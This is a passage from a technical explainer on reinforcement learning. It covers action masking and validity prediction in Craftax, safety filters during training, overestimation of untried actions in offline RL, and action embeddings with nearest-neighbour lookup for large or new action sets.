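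Predicting validity also changes the network's features. To recognize that descending is valid, the network has to compute something different at a ladder than in a corridor. The researchers measured the correlation between the features of states where an action was valid and those of states where it was not. With a mask alone, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher, because the mask handled validity and the network did not need to distinguish the states. With validity prediction, it fell to about 0.4. For descending, the difference was much smaller in the first 200 million steps, when the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85 with a mask alone and 0.65 to 0.7 with validity prediction.

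The predictors were right 99% of the time, but a predictor that called every action invalid would be right more than 80% of the time, because only five to eight of Craftax's 43 actions are usually valid. A predictor could also be right about descending in nearly every state but wrong at each ladder. To counter this, Zabounidis and colleagues gave more weight in training to mistakes that would change the policy's choices the most. Agents using their own predicted masks earned 43.2 in Craftax with this weighting, compared with 21.2 with a standard method that only concentrates on difficult cases.

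Agents using the predicted mask earned a return of 43.2, close to the 43.9 of agents that never had a mask, so for this network the predicted mask did not improve final return. It did help the agents avoid the long period of suppression. With the true mask, agents that also learned to predict validity earned 48.8, against 45.6 for masking alone, but the other two types of network showed no such gain. The simplest type averaged 28.7 with prediction and 30.4 without it.

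Agents that trained with a mask but without validity prediction earned a return of −0.9 in Craftax when tested without the true mask, down from 45.6. The paper leaves unclear how these agents chose actions in that test. The main text describes the test as removing the mask, but the result appears in a column for agents using predicted masks, which these agents never learned to produce. An appendix attributes the drop to the fact that the agent "lacks a classification head", meaning the outputs that predict validity. The agents may therefore have chosen freely among all 43 actions, or they may have used a predictor with random weights that blocked actions arbitrarily.

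Agents trained without a mask have identical results in both columns, which suggests that agents without a predictor chose freely among all actions. The size of the collapse is harder to explain this way. Losing a point of health reduces the reward by 0.1 in Craftax, so an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing gets −0.9. Invalid actions only waste time there, and even an agent that wasted 90% of its turns should sometimes collect a piece of wood. Yet the result was −0.9 or −0.8 in both versions of the game and for all three types of network, with almost no variation between seeds. An agent stuck on one useless action would produce such a result, and so would a mask that blocked everything useful. A randomly weighted predictor should have produced more variation.

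The −0.9 is therefore weak evidence about how much skill a policy keeps when its mask is removed. The same problem applies to the corridor game's drop from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

Even if the Craftax agents did play unmasked, they would probably do worse than the agents in Huang and Ontañón's test. That test's mask covered two of the eight parts of an order, while the Craftax mask decided the validity of every action. A harvesting agent with one valid order in four still brings in resources, but a Craftax agent has to eat, drink and fight to stay alive. Hou and colleagues' agents failed almost completely in the harvesting game, so a policy can fail without its mask even under the milder conditions.

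Validity prediction would not help with an action that was invalid throughout training. The predictor would have been trained only on states where the action was invalid, and the easiest way to fit them is to predict "invalid" everywhere. When the action finally became valid, the predicted mask would probably block it completely, whereas an unmasked policy would try it occasionally.

### Safety filters

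Robots often use a *safety filter*, which checks each command and replaces a dangerous one with the closest safe command. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied such filters on a small drone. Algorithms that learn from their own latest choices train on the command the policy proposed, paired with the reward the corrected command earned. If the policy proposes flying through a wall and the filter substitutes a smooth turn beside it, training rewards the proposal to fly through the wall. A mask gives no such credit to the actions it blocks.

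Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. To reduce this risk, they subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the proposed and corrected commands. In principle, the best policy never proposes a command that needs correcting, though they note that training may not reach that policy. Adding a filter after training can also cause problems. A drone controller trained without one followed its path poorly when a filter was added, because the filter kept altering its commands.

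*Learn With Imagination* (2023) argues that the size of a filter's correction is a poor measure of danger, since a small change to a command can prevent a serious accident. Its method instead penalizes the policy for the violations that would have happened without the filter, so that the policy can stay safe after engineers remove the filter.

Engineers who can keep the filter may not need any of this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards.

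## Why are untried actions often valued too highly?

Agents that learn from a log also use their value estimates for untried actions during training, so one bad estimate can distort the values of actions that the log covers well.

Researchers call this setting *offline reinforcement learning*. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and cannot act until training is over. This is useful where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in driving.

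### Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates

Many of these agents use Q-learning, which moves the estimated value of each recorded action towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ ranges over every action available in $s'$, including actions that never appear there in the log.

Suppose the can-collecting robot's log contains a step in which the battery is low, the robot waits and no can arrives. The log also covers recharging on a low battery, but never searching. The network's estimates in this state are 6.3 for waiting and 7 for recharging. If its estimate for searching happens to be 12, the target for waiting is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Training then raises the estimate for waiting because of an error about searching, and later updates pass the error on to every state that leads to this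 one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same process, in which the maximum selects the most optimistic error and the updates pass it back to earlier states.

The highest estimate among several untried actions tends to be too high even when each estimate is right on average. This is called *maximization bias*. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate then averages about 1.54, or about 2.5 with a hundred actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) simulated such errors and found that the bias grew with the number of actions. It also proved that if $m$ actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero with a mean square of $C$, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$,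 or 0.33 for ten actions with $C = 1$. The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest, because errors on the others then rarely change the maximum.

The bias accumulates over many steps. If every state has ten such actions and the discount factor is 0.99, the inflation in each target is 0.99 times the sum of the next state's inflation and a further 1.54. The inflation $b$ therefore settles where $b = 0.99(b + 1.54)$, which gives $b \approx 152$, so an agent in a world without any rewards would expect a return of about 150. Equal inflation everywhere would not change the agent's choices, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, but in practice the errors differ between actions and states.

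Double DQN reduces overestimation by using one set of weights to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, so an error in the first set does not automatically enter the target. It improved scores on several Atari video games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that it removes the bias only partially. The second set of weights is an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors. For an untried action, even separately trained networks may make similar errors, since they all extrapolate from the same logged actions.

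### Why the error persists offline

An agent that can act corrects these errors by trying the actions it overvalues. If the robot overvalues searching on a low battery, it searches, the battery dies, it receives a reward of −3 and the estimate falls. Offline, the robot can only reread its log, which contains no searches on a low battery, so nothing lowers the estimate of 12.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs missing from the data. These estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum over actions favours the ones that are too high.

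Untried actions can be valued too highly even when the data are perfect. A small example from the same paper shows this with two states and two actions, A and B. Taking B in the first state earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The log shows optimal behaviour, which takes B in the first state to reach the second, then A to return. One older method estimates an action's value from logged examples of that action in similar states. The log has only one example of each action, so each action gets the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the method values B at 5.26 and A at 4.74. The agent therefore picks B everywhere, including in the second state, where B earns nothing.

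### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In each test, one agent controlled the robot and produced the data, and a second agent learned from the data without acting. They used three kinds of data:

- everything an agent had experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety;
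- the growing record of an agent still in training, with both agents learning from the same record at the same time;
- a million steps by a trained expert.

The offline agent, which could not act, did much worse in all three tests than the agent that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the second test, the gap was large in every run even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. With expert data, the offline agent soon learned to prefer actions the expert had not taken.

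Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same failure when they trained a simulated running robot on expert data. The agent's returns were negative while its value estimates were enormous, and more data did not help. But the unmodified algorithm often did well on data from a random policy, which includes every kind of action and so leaves few untried.

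The benchmark results that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reported for the running robot show the same contrast. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert:

| Source of the log | Plain algorithm | Copying the log | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
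| Random policy and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

The plain algorithm learned more from random behaviour than from expert behaviour. The expert's log must have contained good examples, because copying it was enough to score 107.

The 2020 paper also compared predicted values with the returns the policies earned. On data logged from mediocre hopping, a method that took the lower of two networks' estimates overestimated the return by about 26 trillion. Taking the lowest of 20 estimates still left an error of 885,000. If the networks' errors had been independent, the lowest of 20 should have been much too low, so the networks probably shared the same errors.

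The problem also occurs when there are few actions to choose from. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on logs from Atari games, and the algorithms scored below both the policy that produced the logs and an agent that learned by playing.

### When do networks estimate untried actions well?

More recent work distinguishes untried actions inside the *convex hull* of the logged actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages, from those outside it. If the log contains motor settings of 0.2 and 0.6, then 0.4 is inside the hull and 0.9 is outside.

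*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that the large errors arise mostly outside the hull, where networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line, as with the kettle priced at 200. The paper trained value networks on four logs of simulated robots and searched for the action that each network valued most. The logged actions had an average size of 62% to 84% of the maximum, while the highest-valued actions averaged 95% to 99%. *Layer normalization*, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, barely changed this. The test shows that the highest-valued actions were beyond most of the data, but not that they were bad.

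Value estimates are more reliable for actions close to the logged ones. A theorem in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that values are likely to generalize well to these actions. The paper's method therefore takes the maximum over actions near the logged ones. Because some error remains, it blends this with the maximum over logged actions alone. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) aims to improve estimates throughout the convex hull of the logged data and just outside it, and argues that most earlier methods restrict the agent too much.

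An action inside the hull can still be unsafe. If logged drivers passed an obstacle on both the left and the right, averaging their steering would mean driving straight into it. Closeness between actions also has to be defined. Motor settings have a natural distance, but the outputs of a network with one output per action do not, and for products or tools the distance depends on how their descriptions are represented.

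### Three kinds of remedy

Batch-constrained Q-learning, a method from Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps the agent near the logged actions. A model trained to imitate the log proposes several actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method ranges from imitation, with one proposal and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with unlimited proposals and adjustments. In the hopping tests, it was the only method that always matched or beat the policy that generated the data, and it performed worse with larger adjustments to actions from an expert's log.

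An agent that stays too close to the log can perform worse than the data allow. Suppose the logging policy chose evenly among ten actions and only one is good. An agent that has to match the log's frequencies takes the good action 10% of the time, although the data are enough to identify it. The 2019 method of Kumar and colleagues therefore lets the agent choose freely among all actions that the logging policy took with some minimum probability. According to their analysis, lowering that minimum allows more errors, but raising it may exclude the best policy.

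Another approach lowers the values of untried actions. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training objective in each logged state:

$$\alpha \left( \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \bar{Q}_{\text{log}}(s) \right)$$

The first term is close to the highest value in the state, the second is the average value of the logged actions there, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training to reduce this penalty lowers the values of high-valued actions and raises those of logged actions. An untried action's value is only lowered, in proportion to the action's softmax probability. If the agent stored a separate number for each action, an untried action's value would keep falling for as long as training continued. In a network, weights shared with logged actions limit the fall. In the 2020 comparison, the method's estimates were too low by between 7 and 43, instead of too high by thousands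 or trillions.

Another option is to avoid taking the maximum over untried actions. Implicit Q-learning updates its values using only logged actions, then trains the policy to copy the better ones. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), this avoids the errors but gives up any gains the agent could have made from unobserved actions.

### Caution that comes from the algorithm

Suppose the shop's log contains no sales of a certain kettle, and nobody knows whether customers would love it or return it. A conservative value network lowers its score in either case, a model that imitates the log rarely proposes it, and a policy that copies logged actions has no example of it. The designers built this avoidance into the agents and can adjust it with a setting such as $\alpha$. Given the same evidence, an agent that starts every estimate too high would try the kettle first.

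The 2025 paper on penalizing infeasible actions illustrates this with a made-up value function that grows with distance from the centre of a square. The training data cover only the points within 0.5 of the centre. An ordinary network gave high values outside that circle, which the paper calls catastrophic overestimation. But by the paper's own formula, the true values keep rising there and reach almost three times the highest value in the data. The paper's fix, layer normalization with larger rewards, pulled the outer estimates down towards zero, further from the true trend. The paper argues that a network "cannot know the ground truth trends beyond the data range", so values there should stay below the best value in the data. This rule is about risk and doesn't depend on anything known about the actions.

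*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that offline methods can learn the right behaviour from wrong rewards. It attributes this partly to a built-in tendency it calls a survival instinct and partly to favourable biases in the data. If an agent behaves well after training on wrong rewards, learning that other actions earn less can't be why it avoids them.

A system can also apply caution when it proposes actions instead of when it values them. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an imitation model to propose actions and finds that plain Q-learning then works well for ranking them. The value network may still overvalue many untried actions, but the agent never considers them, much as if a mask had excluded them. Removing the imitation model would probably expose those errors.

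### Does pessimism discard good actions?

Critics object that cautious methods reject good actions along with bad ones. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data grew. Some of that decline may be due to the smaller share of expert data.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the main theoretical defence of pessimism. A pessimistic agent can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, whereas the guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the agent might consider. If three actions have estimated values of 6 ± 1, 9 ± 8 and 5.5 ± 0.2, a pessimistic agent compares the low ends, 5, 1 and 5.3, and picks the third. If the first action is really the best, it is worth at most 7, so the agent loses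 at most 1.7. If the second is the best, it could be worth 17 and the agent could lose almost 12. The guarantee ensures only that the agent makes good use of what the log covers. The agent can still miss an excellent untried action, because the uncertainty about its value may have no limit.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) reply differently in *Generalization in offline RL*, arguing that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. They trained networks on pessimistic values for a simulated arm mounted at one of four points on a circle, then tested it at other points. When the pessimism was the same at all four points, performance stayed close to optimal even with values lowered by ten times the maximum return. When it differed between the points, performance fell as pessimism increased. However, the experiment tested new situations with familiar actions. Their theorem also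 assumes that the best action still has the highest value after the pessimistic adjustment, which the critics doubt when the best action is untried.

Some methods suppress only certain untried actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sorts them into beneficial and detrimental ones and suppresses the detrimental ones. Its evidence for this sorting is that its value network gives the beneficial group higher values. But the network's estimates for untried actions may be wrong, so this comparison cannot show that the beneficial group would actually earn more reward.

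An agent needs less caution once it can act. The 2025 method that penalizes infeasible actions uses the lowest of several networks' estimates while learning from the log. When the agent starts to collect its own experience, the method switches to an average of some of those estimates so that the agent can still explore.

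## How do action embeddings and nearest-neighbour lookup handle very large action sets?

When there are too many actions to score, an agent may have to consider only a few candidates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of recommender systems such as those of YouTube and Amazon, which choose among hundreds of millions of items. The paper's method gives every action a position in a space, called an embedding. The policy chooses a point in that space, and the agent considers only the real actions nearby. A new action can become a candidate as soon as it has a position.

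### Why one output per action stops working

Memory is one limit on giving each action its own output. A network with 256 state features and one output for each of 13,138 products needs about 3.4 million weights in its last layer, which is manageable. But a warehouse that sets a stock level between 0 and 66 for each of 20 items has $67^{20}$ possible actions, about $3 \times 10^{36}$, and no computer could store that many outputs.

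With very large action sets, training experience is usually a much tighter limit than memory. A million recommendations spread over 13,138 products average about 76 trials per product, across all kinds of customers. The shortage would matter less if the network learned about other products from each trial.

Zhou, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*, measured how much learning transfers between actions by adding duplicate actions to simple control tasks. With five copies of every action and no transfer between them, learning should take about five times as long. It took at most twice as long, so some learning did transfer, presumably through the layers that all actions share. In a pendulum task, five copies did no harm, 15 slowed learning, and with 50 the agent settled on a worse policy. An agent that updated all copies of an action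 together learned as fast with the copies as without them.

Policy networks with one output per action have similar trouble. In *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Akkerman, Luy and colleagues (2023) found that such a network could not learn a good policy for a maze with 4,096 actions.

An action-in network eases both problems but is slow on large action sets. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' agent ran at 1.5 training steps per second when it scored all 13,138 items at every step.

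### Choosing a point, then looking up real actions

The method of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, which they call Wolpertinger, chooses an action in three steps:

1. A network called the *actor* reads the state and outputs a point in the embedding space, the *proto-action*. There is usually no real action at exactly that point.
2. A lookup finds the $k$ real actions closest to the point in straight-line distance. Approximate search methods can do this in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.
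3. A second network, the *critic*, reads the state and each candidate's position and estimates its action value. The agent takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

Suppose a shop describes each kettle by its price and capacity, both on a scale from 0 to 10. For one customer, the actor outputs the point (5, 5).

| Kettle | Position | Distance from (5, 5) | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
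| A | (5, 6) | 1 | 2 |
| B | (7, 5) | 2 | 6 |
| C | (5, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| D | (1, 5) | 4 | 9 |

With $k = 1$, the agent recommends A without using the critic. With $k = 3$, the critic compares A, B and C, and the agent recommends B. It misses D, the best kettle, because D is not among the three nearest.

Now the shop adds kettle E at (7, 5.5), beside B. Its distance from the actor's point is about 2.1, so with $k = 3$ the candidates are A, B and E. The critic has no data on E, but it takes E's position as input and will probably give an estimate close to 6. The agent is about as likely to recommend E as B. The estimate would be the same if E leaked, because price and capacity don't indicate whether a kettle leaks.

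With $k = 1$, the agent can recommend E without an estimate for it. If the actor outputs (7, 6) for another customer, E is at distance 0.5 and B is at distance 1, so the agent recommends E where it used to recommend B.

New actions can also push old ones off the candidate list, as E did to C. If the shop had instead added two kettles almost identical to A, all three candidates would have been worth about 2, and the agent would have stopped recommending B to this customer.

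During training, the critic learns from the action the agent actually took and the reward that followed. The actor moves its point in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. In the example, that is probably towards B, so the point may eventually get close enough for $k = 1$ to select B. It may never reach D, which lies in the opposite direction.

### How many candidates are enough?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues analyse a simplified case. Each candidate has a probability $p$ of being bad, with a value $c$ below that of the actor's point. Otherwise its value is equally likely to be anywhere within $b$ of the value at that point, where $b \le c$. The best possible candidate is therefore worth $b$ more than the point. On average, the best of $k$ candidates falls short of this by

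$$p^k(c-b) + \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1-p^{k+1}}{1-p}$$

The first term covers the case where all $k$ candidates are bad, which quickly becomes rare as $k$ grows. The second shrinks more slowly because each extra candidate brings the best one only a little closer to the maximum. With $p = 0.2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, the average shortfall is 2.0 for one candidate, 0.66 for three, 0.23 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

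The calculation assumes that the critic ranks the candidates correctly. If the critic makes errors, a longer list also makes it more likely to overvalue one of them, as with untried actions in logged data. Tavakoli and colleagues suggest that computing learning targets from a moderate number of sampled actions may reduce overestimation.

The experiments used sets of very different kinds:

| Task | Number of actions | Result with $k = 1$ | Result with more candidates |
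|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | 1 million forces | Good policy | Training too slow with 5,000 candidates |
| Cross a grid while avoiding puddles | 1,048,576 plans of 20 moves | Near-optimal policy | Scoring every plan was too slow to reach the first evaluation |
| Recommend items | 835 | Poor | Better as $k$ increased |
| Recommend items | 13,138 | Failed to learn | 5–10% of the items did about as well as all of them |

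One candidate was enough in the cart task because nearly equal forces have nearly equal effects. In the puddle grid, many plans are equally good, so the closest plan to the actor's point is usually good enough. The recommendation tasks were less regular, in that some items were good in many states, while some states required a specific item that was rarely useful elsewhere.

Even with embeddings, the agents still had to try actions, and they also needed help with exploration. In the larger recommendation tasks, an agent that explored at random typically reached about half the performance of one that explored among items the simulator marked as likely to be good. The action sets were fixed from the start, so these experiments, unlike those of Jain and colleagues, do not test actions that arrive after training.

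### Where the positions come from

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues assumed that someone supplies a vector describing each action. For the cart, the vector was just the force. For the puddle grid, it listed the action's 20 moves, each written as (0, 1) or (1, 0). The choice of vector affects the results. On a recommendation task with 49 items, 20-dimensional vectors gave steadier learning than 200-dimensional ones when the agent considered few candidates.

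Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, learn the positions from the changes that actions cause. They train two networks together on recorded steps. The first maps the states before and after an action to a position, and the second predicts from that position which action the agent took. Training minimizes the average of $-\ln \hat{P}$, where $\hat{P}$ is the predicted probability of the true action. The loss is 0.69 when $\hat{P}$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

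For example, if a robot can walk north by 1 metre or by 1.1 metres, both actions change its state in nearly the same way, so the first network will tend to give them similar positions. Afterwards, the agent no longer needs the first network, because its policy chooses a position directly and the second network converts it into an action. Chandak and colleagues prove that some policy of this form is optimal, provided a position contains all the information in a change of state that helps identify the action.

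The training does not use rewards, so it can make progress even when rewards are rare or noisy. But actions with the same effect on the state and different rewards can end up close together. If the state after a sale records only that a kettle was bought, a kettle that earns the shop 1 and one that earns it 10 can get similar embeddings.

The paper reports large gains on two recommendation problems with thousands of items. Tests by developers of competing methods have been less favourable. Akkerman and colleagues, using code that Chandak provided, found that the method learned well with up to a million actions but not beyond. In *Breaking the Grid*, it did about as well as an ordinary policy network when recommending from 343 films, with median returns of 844 and 876. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but the researchers in this comparison tried similar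 numbers of settings for both.

Demonstrations are a third source. Chandak and colleagues cite Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) for learning action representations from recorded expert behaviour. These records include the actions experts choose in different situations, so a method could, for instance, place two tools close together because experts use them for the same jobs.

Neither learned approach can place a new action in the embedding space before anyone has used it, because the action appears in no recorded steps or demonstrations. A new action has a position from the start only if it has a description made in advance, such as the price and capacity of kettle E. Chandak and colleagues' 2020 method for growing action sets therefore updates its embeddings once the agent has data on the new actions.

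### Searching without a list of actions

Wolpertinger has to store the position of every action, so it runs out of memory on sets as large as the $67^{20}$ combinations of stock levels. Akkerman and colleagues' dynamic neighbourhood construction avoids this storage by using the regular spacing of such sets. It rounds the actor's output to the nearest real action, then generates neighbours by changing one component at a time, for example by ordering one more unit of a single item. With 20 items and changes of one unit up or down, this gives 40 neighbours, compared with almost 3.5 billion if all the items could change at once.

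The critic scores the neighbours, and the search usually moves to the best one and repeats. Sometimes it accepts a worse action to escape a local optimum. This lets the method reach combinations that differ from the starting point in several components. Akkerman and colleagues ran it on sets with up to $10^{73}$ actions.

*Breaking the Grid* draws candidates at random from a box around the actor's point, choosing each component separately and favouring values close to the point. In a large maze, each action had ten components, and each component could move up to two steps in either direction. The box then contained $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and the method sampled 20 of them. Even an action exactly at the actor's point had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of becoming a candidate.

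The paper also changes how the actor learns. In Wolpertinger, the actor follows the critic's estimates at the proto-action. The critic has trained only on real actions, so the proto-action is itself a never-taken action whose score no reward has corrected. The 2026 method instead scores 40 real actions near the proto-action and moves the actor towards an average of their positions that gives the best ones the most weight. On a large maze, its median reward was 9.63, compared with 8.79 when the actor followed the critic's estimates at the proto-action.

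The two papers report different results for neighbourhood construction. In the 2023 paper, it clearly beat simple rounding on a warehouse problem and a factory scheduling problem. In the 2026 paper, which shares some researchers with the first, it had slightly higher costs than a rounding method on the warehouse problem and did much worse on a different version of the scheduling problem. That paper's own method beat both. The papers used different training algorithms and rounding methods, so the advantage of searching among neighbours may depend a good deal on the set-up.

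### How much of the gain comes from the critic?

These systems combine an actor that proposes actions with a critic that takes descriptions of actions as input, and much of their performance may come from the critic. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' recommendation tasks, the actor alone did badly, and performance improved as the critic compared more items. An agent whose critic compared every item would not need the actor, which mainly saved time in these tasks.

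Tavakoli and colleagues built an agent that learns action values with an action-in network and trains its proposal networks to copy the best actions found so far. The agent matched or beat DDPG, the algorithm that trains Wolpertinger, on 14 of 16 simulated control tasks, although DDPG had trained for at least ten times as many steps.

The direct comparison with a one-output-per-action network is weaker evidence. On tasks with 9 and 729 possible actions, both networks reached similar final performance, and the action-in network learned faster. But the action-in network also used sampled candidates and learned proposals, which the one-output version did not need, so the comparison does not show how much of the faster learning came from taking action descriptions as input.

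Learned proposals matter when the agent can score only a few actions. In Tavakoli and colleagues' tests, cutting the number of sampled actions from 1,000 to 2 made little difference to final performance as long as the agent kept its learned proposals. When it chose between only two random samples, performance fell sharply, particularly for robots with more controls.

### Does near mean similar in value?

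Both the lookup and the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions rely on nearby actions having similar values. Akkerman and colleagues express this as a limit on how fast values change with distance:

$$|Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')| \le L\,\|a - a'\|$$

Here $\|a - a'\|$ is the distance between two actions and $L$ is a constant. They prove that some $L$ always exists for a finite set of actions, so only its size indicates how similar the values of neighbouring actions must be. Among the four original kettles, the steepest change is between A and B, whose values differ by 4 over a distance of about 2.2, so $L \approx 1.8$. If that limit also held for kettle E, which is 0.5 away from B, E's value would be within 0.9 of B's. But the data on the old kettles cannot show that the limit holds for E.

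The assumption is reasonable for quantities, such as the force on a cart, but it can fail if a small change in quantity makes the cost jump. In the warehouse problem, ordering anything incurs a shared cost, so ordering one unit of one item can be much worse than ordering nothing. Akkerman and colleagues added a similar jump to a maze with a tile that deducts 20 points and sends the agent back to the start. Rounding did as well as searching among neighbours in the plain maze, but it became unstable when the tile was added, and methods that compared neighbours with a critic did better.

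Treating dissimilar actions as similar can slow learning. Zhou and colleagues added actions that each pick one of the original actions at random, and told one agent to treat all the added actions as the same. In two of three tasks, it learned more slowly than the unmodified agent. They suspect that updating all the random actions together disturbed the values of the original actions through the shared weights.

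The critic can correct such errors for familiar actions. If a bad kettle sits among good ones, the critic can learn this from returned kettles, and the agent will then choose one of its neighbours. Nobody has returned a new kettle yet, so the critic has to estimate its value from its neighbours, and comparing more candidates does not improve that estimate. A larger $k$ also fixes only some lookup failures. It can bring in a good action slightly too far from the actor's point, but with kettle E in the shop, kettle D would remain out of reach until $k = 5$.

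*Breaking the Grid* includes a small test of a trained agent on a larger action set. In its maze, each action combines four choices from five options, namely doing nothing or pushing in one of four directions. In one version, the numbering of the directions follows their order around a circle, and in the other it is random. The 2026 method learned both versions almost equally well, with median rewards of 9.58 and 9.50. When the researchers added two options without retraining, the reward fell to 8.28 in the ordered maze and to −4.95 in the random one, which means the agent never reached the goal. With four added options, it fell to −4.48 even in the ordered maze.

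The maze spaces its directions evenly, so the test probably combines new actions with old ones whose directions have changed. Even so, the random maze shows that an agent can learn to use an arbitrary arrangement of actions very well, so good performance on familiar actions is not evidence that their positions will predict the value of a new one.

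## Can a trained policy use new actions without further training?

In card games too, a network can handle familiar actions without information about their properties. *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"* (2024) trained networks on cards from a single release of the game to predict players' choices. On those cards, networks given an arbitrary code for each card did about as well as those given its properties. On cards from other releases, the network with one code per card did no better than chance. The best network, which received each card's properties, its picture and data on how people used it, predicted almost 43% of the choices. Usage data exist only after people have played with a card, so they would not help on its release day.

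A trained policy needs information that connects a new action to what it has learned. Someone can test the action beforehand and give the policy the results, or the agent can try the action itself and use the outcome without changing the policy's weights.

### Turning tests of an action into an embedding

Jain and colleagues' 2020 study with the ball puzzles relies on tests done beforehand, outside the puzzles that the agent has to solve. For each tool, the researchers make 1,024 recordings of how it changes the path of a test ball launched from various positions, at various angles and speeds. A cannon, for example, catches the ball and fires it in a fixed direction.

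An *encoder* network then compresses each tool's recordings into one embedding of 128 numbers. During training, a second network has to reconstruct every recording from this embedding and a few extra numbers specific to that recording. Whatever the recordings have in common, such as the direction in which a conveyor belt pushes the ball, is therefore best stored in the embedding. A simpler encoder, which compressed each recording separately and averaged the results, grouped similar tools together less clearly, and policies that used its embeddings did worse.

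The encoder trains only on the training tools and never uses rewards. When a new tool arrives, the researchers record tests of it and run the recordings through the encoder to get an embedding, without any further training. Training the encoder on the test tools as well hardly changed the policy's results.

The policy is an action-in network. Its *utility function* scores each available action using the action's embedding and a vector computed from the state. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities.

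In the ball puzzles, the agent also has to decide where on the screen to put the tool. A separate network chooses the position from the state alone. Adding the chosen tool as an input to this network made little difference to the success rate.

### Training on changing sets of actions

A policy needs more than action descriptions to use new actions well. If all of the roughly 1,050 training tools are available in every episode (one attempt at a puzzle), the agent can rely on a few of them, and training then adjusts the utility function mainly for tools like those.

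Jain and colleagues therefore give the agent a random selection of actions in each episode. With 50 tools per episode, any given tool is available only about once in 21 episodes, so the agent has to learn which properties make a tool useful.

They also reward the agent for varied choices by adding $\beta H$ to the reward, where $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$ is the *entropy* of the policy. With 50 tools, $H$ is 0 if the policy always picks the same one and $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ if it picks each with equal probability. The ball puzzles use $\beta = 0.005$, so the bonus is at most 0.02 per step, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

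The researchers reserve a quarter of the actions as validation actions. They use these to set $\beta$ and the size of the random selection, and to choose which saved version of the policy to keep.

They tested the method in four environments:

| Task | Actions | Information about each action | Actions available per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place tools so that a ball reaches a goal | 2,111 tools | 1,024 paths of a test ball | 50 |
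| Stack shapes into a tall, stable tower | 810 shapes | 1,024 pictures from different viewpoints | 20 |
| Cross a 9×9 grid through a gap in a wall of lava | 1,024 skills of five moves each | 1,024 paths through an empty grid | 50 |
| Recommend products to simulated users | 10,000 products | A ready-made vector of 16 numbers | 500 |

### Why nearest-neighbour choice failed

Jain and colleagues compared the methods on new actions in three ball puzzles and the three other environments. The policy with the utility function did best on all six tasks.

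One method it was compared with outputs a point in the embedding space and takes the closest available action, like Wolpertinger with a single candidate. It did worse even on the training actions. The researchers suggest that the policy struggled to learn where to put the point so that the right action would be closest.

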